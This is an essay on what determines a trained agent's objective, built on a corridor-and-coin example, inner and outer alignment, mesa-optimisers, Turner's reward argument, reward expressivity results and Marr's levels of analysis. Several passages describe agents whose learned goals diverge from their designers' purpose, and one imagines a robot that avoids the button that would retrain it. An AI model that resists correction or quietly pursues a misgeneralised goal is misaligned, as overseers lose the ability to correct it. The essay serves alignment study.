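# What fixes a trained agent's objective: the task it was designed for, or its environment and behaviour

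## The question, and the different things called an agent's objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions in some environment, such as a chess board, a warehouse or a web browser. Engineers usually train a modern agent rather than write out what it should do in each situation. During training, the agent acts, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

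A trained agent's objective, or goal, can mean the purpose its designers had in mind, the score that training raised, the pattern in the agent's behaviour, or something inside the agent that may work as a goal. People speak of these as though they were one thing, and most of the time they agree, so nobody has to choose between them. When they disagree, it is unclear which of them, if any, settles what the agent's objective is.

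### A corridor with a coin in it

The problem is clearest in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A small example is enough to introduce its vocabulary.

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. A coin lies in cell 5. The agent gets a reward of 1 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. Each run, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 5.

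The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given step. Here it is the agent's cell and the coin's cell, both of which the agent can see, so every episode begins in state (3, 5). The *actions* are "left" and "right". The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance. The *reward* is the number that follows each action, and the *reward function* is the rule that assigns those numbers.

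Since a task usually takes more than one step, training tries to raise the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the coin gets 0 for its first step and 1 for its second, a return of 0.9. An agent that first steps left and then turns back touches the coin on its fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting makes the direct route better, since the two walks would score the same if γ were 1.

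Training begins with a policy that moves at random and so finds the coin in half its episodes. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Soon the agent goes right from cells 2, 3 and 4 almost every time. The designers then freeze the parameters and put the agent to use. The situations it learned in are its training environment, and those it meets afterwards are its deployment environment.

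In deployment, somebody puts the coin in cell 1. The agent starts in cell 3, walks right, and arrives at an empty cell 5. (The example is a stripped-down version of what Langosco and colleagues saw in the video game CoinRun, as the online essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* recounts.)

If the agent's goal was the coin, it made a mistake, perhaps because it believes coins are in cell 5 whatever it sees. If its goal was the right-hand end, it succeeded. Its goal may instead have been reward, and it went where reward used to come from. It may also have had no goal, only a habit of going right.

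We cannot decide between these from the training record. In training, the agent only had to choose in states (2, 5), (3, 5) and (4, 5), so no reward depended on what it would do with the coin in cell 1. A different reward function could give 1 for reaching cell 5, whether or not the coin is there. In the training corridor, this function and the actual one assign the same number to every possible episode, so the same algorithm with the same random choices would have produced the same agent from either. With the coin in cell 1, the two functions rank walking left and walking right in opposite orders.

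*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation. On this account, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preference it expresses between policies. By that standard, "1 for the coin" and "1 for cell 5" mean the same thing in the training corridor but different things outside it.

### Purpose, score, pattern and mechanism

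Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what some process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. In the paper's example, a bottle cap has a purpose because a person searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it doesn't search for anything itself.

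We usually learn the designers' purpose from a *task description*, a statement in words of what the system is for. In the corridor it might be "collect the coin". The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the system to raise or lower, here the expected discounted return over the training episodes. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective. It is a formula in a program, and it can differ from what the designers meant. A designer who wanted coins collected but rewarded the system for reaching cell 5 would notice nothing wrong until the coin moved.

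The *behavioural objective* is the goal an agent appears to pursue, judging by what it does. Hubinger and colleagues define it more precisely as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour. In the training episodes, "coin" and "cell 5" fit the behaviour equally well. After the episode with the moved coin, "cell 5" fits better. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the notion applies trivially to any system. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because one can always define a function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, but knowing that function isn't useful.

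A *represented objective* is a goal encoded inside the system that helps cause its choices. Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower idea, the *mesa-objective*. They call a trained system a *mesa-optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high by a criterion it explicitly represents. That criterion is its mesa-objective. Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs even if only one of them is a mesa-optimiser.

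The corridor makes that concrete. Here are four agents that training could have produced:

- One holds a list: in cells 2, 3 and 4, go right.
- Another stores "cell 5" as a target and tries out sequences of moves on an internal map until it finds one that ends there.
- Another runs the same kind of search but looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and its prediction, left over from training, is that cell 5 pays.
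- The last searches for a route to the coin, but ignores what it sees and assumes that the coin lies in cell 5.

All four agents walk right, both in training and when the coin moves. Their behaviour so far is identical, but the list has no represented objective, while of the other three, one has the right-hand cell as its objective, one has reward and one has the coin.

Why training does not sort such agents out is the subject of a companion text by the same group, *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019). It writes the relation as a pair of nested maximisations, on the simplifying assumption that the trained system finds the best policy by its own lights:

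θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for a policy. On the left, training picks the parameters whose policy does best by the training objective, O_base. On the right, the system with parameters θ computes the policy that does best by its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa affects the choice of θ only through the policy it leads to, so two different internal objectives that yield the same policy in the training environment get the same score.

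The same text gives an example in which training contains evidence that separates two objectives but does not select between them. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends on the lamp. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward is for the lamp rather than the button press. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can, so training that scores behaviour cannot favour one over the other.

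Two gaps can therefore separate what designers want from what a mesa-optimiser pursues. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, outer alignment is the problem of matching the training objective to the programmers' intention, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective. They call a system pseudo-aligned when its mesa-objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might still go to doors, it might go just as competently to red things, or it might fail.

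### Does training on reward make reward the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that maximising reward is generally not the goal of a trained agent, although textbooks often describe it as the goal of reinforcement learning agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

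The argument starts from the fact that reward feeds into an update that makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner describes this as chiselling grooves into the agent's cognition. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if they were already there and contributing. The robot may later learn how the button works. But if it has come to care about tidying, it could foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button, and its current aims would give it a reason not to.

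*Models Don't "Get Reward"* proposes comparing training to selective breeding, rather than to the usual example of giving a dog biscuits for sitting. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, kills the rest, and repeats the process until a dog sits on command. None of the dogs ever receives a biscuit. Likewise, the agent in the corridor never observes its reward. The program computes the reward after the agent acts and uses it to change the parameters. Once the parameters are frozen, the program could stop computing reward without changing anything the agent does.

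Turner thinks training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek reward. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, so if selection always worked that way, humans would aim at genetic fitness, and by and large they do not. Selection for reward also selects equally for whatever always comes along with reward. Every update that favoured touching the coin also favoured reaching cell 5 and moving right. Some theorems show that certain algorithms must converge to a reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that their conditions do not hold for real agents, which would soon destroy themselves if they tried every action once.

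Turner later added a note limiting the essay's claims to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the environment. Turner also grants in the essay that some agents may come to value reward, since some humans seem to.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that, for a system that understands its world well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" should outscore "complete the task", so training should favour it over time. He wrote that incomplete exploration would preserve the task-completing agent only if reward and task completion never diverged in practice, which is a very strong condition. Richard Ngo replied that an agent may settle on other goals before training converges. Another critical post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, describes a simple policy-adjusting algorithm whose trained network comes to act as a statistical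 model of when the source of reward has changed. This network pursues reward even though the algorithm that trained it contains no model of anything.

Given the evidence of the corridor, I think Turner's central point survives these objections. An agent trained on reward does not necessarily pursue reward. The objections do show that it can, and finding out how often it does takes experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests language models for reward-seeking.

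Part of the disagreement is about words. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, commented that their 2019 paper already contained the point about reinforcement, and that whether to call reward an "objective" is a choice of terminology. Turner thought the word misleading. The post *Two notions of a goal* proposes a middle course that separates two kinds of goal. One is a success metric, such as reward, which guides learning, and the other is a target state, which the agent's actions aim at. The post argues that if an agent keeps learning while in use, reward has to count as something optimised, because the agent must weigh pursuing its present targets against finding out about better ones, a trade-off the frozen corridor agent doesn't face.

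### Three questions in one

An agent's "objective" can mean what the agent is supposed to do, the goal that best predicts what it will do, or what inside it causes its choices.

An engineer deciding whether to file a fault report about the corridor agent needs to know what it is supposed to do, and "collect the coin" is a good answer. Someone predicting its next move should instead use "the right-hand end". That prediction is still incomplete, because in a corridor of seven cells "the right-hand end", "cell 5" and "two steps right of the start" may no longer be the same place. Someone repairing the agent needs to know whether it contains a list, a target cell, a prediction of reward or a false assumption about coins, because each requires a different repair.

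These answers do not contradict one another, but it is a mistake to treat an answer to one question as settling another, for instance by inferring from the designers' purpose what the agent will do somewhere new. The training objective is especially easy to misuse in this way. People use it to state what the agent should do, to predict what it will do and to describe how it works internally. In the corridor, it is a poor guide to both the agent's behaviour and its internal workings.

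Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers have proposed several things that might fix an agent's objective:

- The objective is the task for which its designers built it.
- The objective belongs to what David Marr, who studied vision, called the computational level: an account of what a system computes and why that computation suits its task in its world.
- The objective depends partly on the agent's surroundings, so that the same mechanism can have different objectives in different places.
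- The objective is the past outcome because of which learning or selection reinforced the behaviour.
- The objective is the goal that best predicts the agent's behaviour, in line with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of beliefs and desires.
- The objective is a goal represented inside the agent that helps cause its choices.
- No objective is there to be found as a plain fact about the agent, because, as *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) holds, goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

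## The designer's answer: the objective is the task the system was built for

Engineers who built the corridor agent would probably say that its objective is to collect coins, because that is what they built it for. This treats the agent like any other manufactured thing, and it rests on a short argument:

- Artefacts get their purposes from their makers.
- A trained agent is an artefact.
- An agent's objective is its purpose.
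- So a trained agent's objective is what its makers built it to do.

People usually leave out the premise that an agent's objective is the same as its purpose, because it sounds obviously true. It is the weakest premise in the argument, though the others need some defence too.

### Trained agents as artefacts

Philosophers call the claim that makers fix an artefact's purpose *intentionalism*. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, illustrates it with the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle's remark that we can learn a microwave oven's function by asking the engineers, who designed it to heat food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Karen Neander holds that a designer who selects an object for an effect they merely hope it will have gives it that function, even if the object fails to produce the effect.

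A trained agent fits the encyclopedia's standard definition of an artefact because somebody makes it intentionally, for a purpose, by modifying some material. It can be an artefact even though nobody picks its parameters one by one. Breeders don't pick genes one by one either, and Eaton counts bred animals as living artefacts. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) classifies AI systems as one would aeroplanes, by what their designers meant them to do and the social setting they were meant for.

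The standard definition of an artefact excludes unintended by-products, such as the shavings from a woodcarving. The corridor agent may therefore be an artefact, while its habit of going right is more like a by-product. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) predicts that complex artefacts will behave in ways their makers did not intend, because their many parts interact with environments that no designer can fully anticipate.

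### Why we can say that an agent failed

The designer's answer is best at explaining failure. Eaton argues that any account of function must supply a standard that a thing can fall short of. A spoon with a hole in it is a broken spoon because it can't do what it should. Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire, and one survey found that only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together. If a thing's function were whatever it regularly does, most of these objects would not have the function they were designed for.

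When somebody moves the coin and the corridor agent walks to an empty cell 5, a person who knew only its behaviour could say that it walks right perfectly. Under the designer's answer, it failed at the task it was built for, which is to collect the coin. The same answer applies in the first minutes of training, when the agent moves at random and finds the coin half the time. Its objective is already to collect the coin, although it often fails.

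Theories that base function on past success have trouble with new devices that never work. Ruth Millikan's theory relies mainly on a history of copying, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she appeals to the maker's intention for prototypes. For example, a prototype can opener that never works is still supposed to open cans, because its maker intended it to.

The European Union's AI Act uses the same idea. Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and its intended purpose as the use its provider intends. Measuring performance in this sense therefore requires knowing what use the provider intended.

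### Which description counts

One of Eaton's two reasons for rejecting intentionalism is that depositing a maker's goal in an inanimate object would take something like magic. This objection seems answerable. A birthday present is a present because of what the giver did, and the object doesn't have to contain any trace of that. Purposes could depend on makers in the same way.

Eaton's other reason is harder to answer. Edison thought of the phonograph as a machine for dictation, talking books and recording last words, with music almost an afterthought, and he then resisted its use for music. If makers determine what their devices are for, people used record players for decades for something other than their function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists what philosophers have proposed determines function instead: the users, the thing's role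 in a larger system, and its history of selection and use.

Even if the designers determine an agent's objective, they have usually described it in more than one way. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that writes scenarios of AI development, distinguishes the goals developers intend from the goals they write down, because a written specification can have consequences nobody wanted. The code that computes the reward is another description of the objective, and a user may add one more.

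Extending the corridor example can show how far these diverge. The agent now has owners who want lost coins returned, and a later version of it can read typed instructions. The coin is now in cell 1.

| Description | What it contains | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' purpose | Get lost coins back to the people who lost them | Going left and bringing the coin back |
| Written specification | "Walk to the right-hand end and collect the coin" | Nothing fully; going right satisfies half of it |
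| Reward code | 1 for touching the coin, discounted at each step | Going left and touching the coin, even if it stays on the floor |
| User's instruction | "Leave the coin until I have photographed it" | Staying out of cell 1 |

It is natural to rank the makers' purpose above both the specification and the code. If the engineers notice that the code rewards touching a coin, they will rewrite the code rather than decide that they had wanted coins touched all along. They can correct the specification in the same way if it doesn't match their purpose.

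A user's instruction has authority only if the makers built the agent to take orders, in which case obeying is part of its purpose. Otherwise the user is putting the agent to a use of their own, as Eaton does when she scrubs pots with a fork. Under the AI Act, the provider's intention determines a system's purpose, and use outside that purpose counts as misuse even when the provider could have foreseen it. But the Act also recognises general-purpose systems, whose makers may intend little more than "do what users ask, within limits". Users then supply most of the content of the objective.

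Giving priority to the designer's purpose is difficult because purposes are often vague. One engineer may have wanted coins returned, another may have wanted a good demonstration, and perhaps neither considered what the agent should do about a foreign coin. The AI Act avoids this vagueness by defining the intended purpose as the one specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A defender of the designer's answer could adopt that definition, but in the corridor it could make a badly drafted sentence about the right-hand end authoritative, even if the sentence misstates what the designers wanted.

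### Why a task is not a reward function

One way to make the task precise is to identify it with a reward function. Many researchers have assumed that this leaves out nothing about the task. Their *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis by separating two steps. A designer, Alice, thinks of a task, then writes a reward function to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. They asked whether Alice can always convey her task with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state).

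They considered three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy has the same expected return from the starting state, and every other policy has a lower one.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others, and the expected returns must follow her ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks whole sequences of states and actions, for instance to say that reaching the goal safely within thirty steps is fine, and so is reaching a halfway point within twenty.

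For each kind they proved that there are tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. To make this concrete, let an agent pass through room 1 and then room 2, dropping a coin into a red tin or a blue tin in each. It should use each colour once. The state records only which room the agent is in. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two rooms, the four policies have these returns:

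- red, then blue: r₁(red) + γr₂(blue)
- blue, then red: r₁(blue) + γr₂(red)
- red both times: r₁(red) + γr₂(red)
- blue both times: r₁(blue) + γr₂(blue)

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Yet the task takes one short sentence to state, and anyone could check whether the agent had done it.

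Alice could avoid this problem by adding to the state which tin already holds a coin. She could then reward the agent in room 2 for using the empty one. The tasks a Markov reward can express therefore depend on how somebody has described the environment. The task "go all the way round the grid, in either direction" has the same problem, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going.

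Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all of their settings some of the sets were inexpressible. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a finite environment whenever one exists, and reports when none does.

Another of their theorems matters more for trained agents. A task can be expressible as a reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. So even if Alice wants the same thing in every environment, she may need to know which one Bob will be in before she can write it as a reward function.

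How much this damages the reward hypothesis depends on what counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats two policies as interchangeable if they lead to the same outcomes, which removes one counterexample, where the policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, report the general result of this work, that a Markov reward can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. One axiom requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable, so a Markov reward cannot capture the purpose of a designer who thinks some amounts of happiness and justice cannot be compared. Another excludes some common attitudes to risk.

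Other notations also cannot express some objectives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time, can express some orderings of policies that Markov reward cannot. But when the environment and the policies are deterministic, it can only sort policies into two classes, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst.

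These theorems describe what a perfect maximiser of the reward would do and do not cover learning. They still show that the designer's answer cannot rely on the reward code to define the task precisely, because the code is an attempt to express a task the designer already had in mind.

### Reading a reward as evidence

If the reward is a translation of what the designer meant, a machine could try to work back to that meaning. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the written reward, which they call a proxy, as an observation about the true reward. They assume that a proxy tends to produce behaviour its designer considers good in the environment the designer had in mind.

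Let φ(ξ) be a list of features of a trajectory ξ, such as the number of steps on grass, and let a reward function be a list of weights on those features. The designer's true weights are w*, the written weights are w̃, and M̃ is the training environment. Then the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)])

where the expectation is over the trajectories of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃. The number β stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer writes at random, and a large β means the designer nearly always picks a proxy that works well.

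Bayes' rule turns this round. If φ̃ is the average feature list of that same robot, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone saw the proxy. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the designer could have written, so that a reward function does not become more probable just by assigning high reward to every behaviour.

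In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures a world of dirt and grass and writes a reward for it, but the robot then meets lava. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 whatever proxy Alice might have written, so the true weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z̃. If true lava weights of 0 and −10 were equally likely before the robot saw Alice's proxy, they are equally likely afterwards, even if her proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

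The robot can infer only that Alice's reward is no guide to lava, not that lava is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add a cautious planner, which samples possible true rewards and picks the route that does best in the worst case. Suppose the straight route crosses two cells of lava, and the way round takes four extra steps on grass, each with a reward of −0.2. A robot that takes the proxy literally goes straight. The cautious robot compares a possible loss of 20 with a certain loss of 0.8 and goes round.

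In the simulations, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When robots had a separate indicator for each terrain, those that used the inference avoided the lava far more reliably than literal ones. The inference also helped when robots had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. All the robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into one of the familiar terrains. Literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Robots that used the inference did worse because it had to use a reward that was linear in the raw readings to account for behaviour planned on the sorted terrain.

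As the paper acknowledges, this caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In the corridor example, the makers wrote "1 for touching the coin", but "1 for reaching cell 5" produces the same behaviour in the training corridor, so the two fit the evidence equally well. When the coin moves, a robot that reasons this way becomes unsure whether its makers cared about coins, although they had said so in the code. Unless P(w) already favours coins, the method ignores what any human reader would infer from the makers' choice of words.

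More environments help designers write a reward that matches the task. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the machine proposes new environments to the designer, who writes a proxy reward with all of them in mind. If the makers saw a corridor with the coin on the left, they would check whether their reward sends the agent left, and would find that "1 for reaching cell 5" does not.

All of this supports part of the designer's answer. It treats the makers' purpose as what a well-built machine should be trying to find out, and it explains how a reward can be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same distinction between a true reward, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and a proxy, which the agent optimises because the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. But on this account, the agent is optimising the proxy rather than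 the designer's preferences.

### Bound by a purpose without pursuing it

The main objection to the designer's answer is that a purpose is a standard to which people hold a system, and the system may have no tendency to meet it. Breeders produced the basset hound to track small game, but we can't infer from that what a particular basset is trying to get when it crosses the kitchen.

Suppose one firm trains an agent to collect coins, and another trains an agent to reach the right-hand end of the corridor. Since their rewards never differ in the training corridor, the two firms can end up with identical agents. According to the designer's answer, these agents have different objectives, even though they behave identically in every situation. In a corridor with the coin on the left, for example, both walk right, through the same internal steps.

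Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose and says the two may differ. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as external. They add that objectives can be deduced from the system's behaviour when nobody has stated them. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department with its work. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not settle any philosophical question.

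A defender can accept the case of the identical agents and use it to support the designer's answer. When both walk to the empty cell, one has failed and the other has succeeded. Their parameters are the same, so we can say that one went wrong only by referring to what its makers built it to do. The makers' purpose also explains why the coin agent exists and why it got the training it did.

That reply works, but the defender has to give up the claim that purpose tells us what the agent pursues. "Objective" now means the standard for judging the agent. The defender could add that purposes often predict behaviour quite well. But they do so only where the design has worked, and whether training has made an agent serve its purpose in a new place is a fact about the agent that we have to find out. A defender who also wants the objective to explain behaviour might fall back on the training objective,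 read as what David Marr called a computational-level account of the system.

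## Marr's computational level: what is computed and why

Someone who thinks an agent's objective is its training objective can appeal to David Marr's work on vision. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires a theory of what it computes and why, including the goal of the computation. If the training objective provides such a theory, we can read the agent's objective from the training code.

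Marr came to the idea of a computational level after being disappointed by how little physiology had explained. By the 1970s, physiologists had found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark moving objects, and cells in the cortex that respond to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) complains that finding a hand detector did not enable anyone to program one, or explain why a brain would need it. Nobody had analysed the problem that these cells were helping to solve.

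### Three levels and a cash register

Marr explains the missing analysis with a supermarket cash register, which he describes at three levels:

- The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. The register adds up prices.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The register may use decimal digits and carry whenever a column exceeds 9.
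- The *implementation* level covers the physical parts, such as wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the register.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Training in the corridor could have produced an agent that followed a list or one that planned a route to cell 5 on an internal map. Both agents compute the same function, which maps what they see to a step right, but they use different algorithms.

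At the computational level, Marr wants separate arguments for the "what" and the "why". The "what" is addition, which has the same properties in Roman numerals as in binary. The "why" is the reason for adding prices rather than, say, multiplying them. Marr finds it in what shoppers expect:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price alone.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
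- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each does not affect the total.
- Buying something and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr says that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right thing to compute. Algebraically, though, other operations satisfy them too. A register that combined prices a and b into ∛(a³ + b³) would obey the laws of zero, order, grouping and refunds, but would charge about £1.26 for two £1 items. Marr's condition that paying for the goods in two separate piles shouldn't change the total rules this out only if we assume that the two payments add up in the ordinary way. So the argument depends on what people want from a shop, which nobody could learn by taking the register apart.

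### From brightness to edges

In vision, the "why" comes from the physical world. One problem Marr studied was how the eye finds the edges of objects. The input is an array I of brightness values on the retina. Marr proposed that, to remove noise, early vision blurs the image with a bell-shaped filter G. It then applies the operator ∇², which measures how the rate of change of brightness is itself changing. The result, ∇²G ∗ I, crosses zero where brightness changes fastest.

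For example, if the brightness values in a row are 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50, the second differences are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. They change sign between the 20 and the 40, where brightness increases most steeply.

Finding zero-crossings is only arithmetic, and Marr warns that we have no right to call them edges unless we can say why. He justifies the name by pointing out that, in our world, sharp changes in brightness often occur at the boundaries of objects. If every surface were densely striped, the same calculation would mostly find stripes.

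### Four readings of the computational level

Marr died young and never clarified what a computational-level theory must contain. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel compare three interpretations and defend a fourth.

Most interpreters think the computational level only states the task, such as turning representations of light into representations of object boundaries, and that explanation begins at the algorithmic level. Marr encourages this reading by beginning his summary of the three levels with the goal of the computation. Daniel Dennett, who reads Marr this way, called the name "computational" misleading. Shagrir and Bechtel object that Marr's theory would then be trivial, because it would only restate what neuroscientists had already found by recording from cells, for example that parts of the visual system respond to oriented lines.

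The philosopher Frances Egan thinks the computational level specifies only a mathematical function. On her view, it doesn't matter to the theory that the inputs represent light, and talk of edges is a gloss added afterwards. Her reading is supported by Marr's remark that, from a computational point of view, ∇²G ∗ I is "a precise specification of what the retina does". But that remark covers only what is computed, and Egan's reading has no place for Marr's demand that we justify the word "edge".

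Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the computational level as a sketch of a mechanism, to be completed by filling in the parts. Marr says that complete understanding takes all three levels, but he also wants an analysis of the task that is independent of the mechanisms in our heads. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that this analysis concerns the environment, while the algorithmic level concerns what happens inside the system. In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik reconciles this point with a mechanistic reading by counting the environment around a mechanism as part of what explains it.

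Shagrir and Bechtel take the "what" to be a mathematical function and the "why" to be the facts about the world that make this function suit the task. Their main example is stereo vision. To judge depth, the visual system must match points in the left eye's image with points in the right eye's. Four points in each image allow 16 pairings, of which only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system looks for a matching in which each point has at most one partner and depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. These rules work because a point on a surface is in one place at a time, and because matter forms objects with mostly smooth surfaces. In a world of spiky objects, a system that followed the same rules could match the wrong points.

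Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, extend this reading of Marr's computational level beyond vision. A network in the brainstem converts signals that encode the eye's velocity into signals that encode its position by performing mathematical integration. Integration is the right function because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity, and researchers used that physical fact to work out what the network computes.

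This reading fits most of what Marr wrote, but Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, argues that it confuses a task with one of its solutions. For example, finding the zero-crossings of ∇²G ∗ I is one way to detect edges. Machine vision now tends to use other methods, partly because zero-crossings miss rounded edges and respond to glare. The best solution also depends on the limits on computation, and Shagrir and Bechtel do not say which solution a mechanism has to match. Rumana proposes instead that a mechanism suits a task if it meets the conditions for succeeding at the task more often than chance.

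Rumana also notices a circularity in Marr's procedure. Marr inferred the task of edge detection partly from the firing of retinal cells, then worked out a possible circuit for those cells partly from the task. Each inference may be sensible, but together they cannot independently confirm that the retina is for detecting edges.

The same problem arises when we try to identify the corridor agent's task. In training, going right works equally well for collecting coins and for reaching the right-hand end. Marr's "why" explains how a function fits a task once we have named the task, but we can't use it to decide which task to name.

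### Rational analysis: assume a goal, derive the behaviour

In psychology, the best-developed way of answering "why" questions is *rational analysis*. Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, used it to predict behaviour from the environment to which people have adapted, rather than from a model of their mental machinery. OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists six steps. Applied to human memory, they go roughly as follows:

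1. **Specify the goal.** Memory should supply the facts a person needs at the moment.
2. **Model the environment.** Some facts are more likely to be needed than others, for instance because they came up recently.
3. **Assume as little as possible about the limits on computation.** Memories become available one after another.
4. **Derive the best behaviour** from the first three steps.
5. **Compare it with the experiments.**
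6. **If the predictions are wrong, revise and repeat.**

A simple version of the fourth step takes one line. Let p be the probability that the next memory is the one needed, G the value of finding it, and C the cost of checking it. Checking is worthwhile as long as

pG > C

Suppose a person checks three memories and gives up before the fourth, and the analyst puts p at 0.12 for the third and 0.06 for the fourth. The person stopped at the best moment if G = 10 and C = 1, but also if G = 20 and C = 2. If the analyst learns that the probabilities were half as large, lowering C to 0.5 while leaving G at 10 makes the behaviour optimal again.

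We can remove a mismatch by changing what we assume about the goal, the environment or the costs. The table shows three sets of assumptions under which the corridor agent does best by always going right.

| Assumed goal | Assumed environment | Assumed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | The coin is in cell 5 in 95 episodes out of 100 | Using the sight of the coin costs a tenth of a coin |
| Reach the right-hand end | The coin may be anywhere | None |
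| Leave the corridor | Both ends are exits | A step left costs four times as much as a step right |

Without discounting, an agent with the first goal averages 0.95 coins per episode if it ignores what it sees and 0.9 if it looks. On that analysis, walking to an empty cell 5 is a reasonable gamble that failed. On the second analysis the walk is a success, and on the third the coin is irrelevant.

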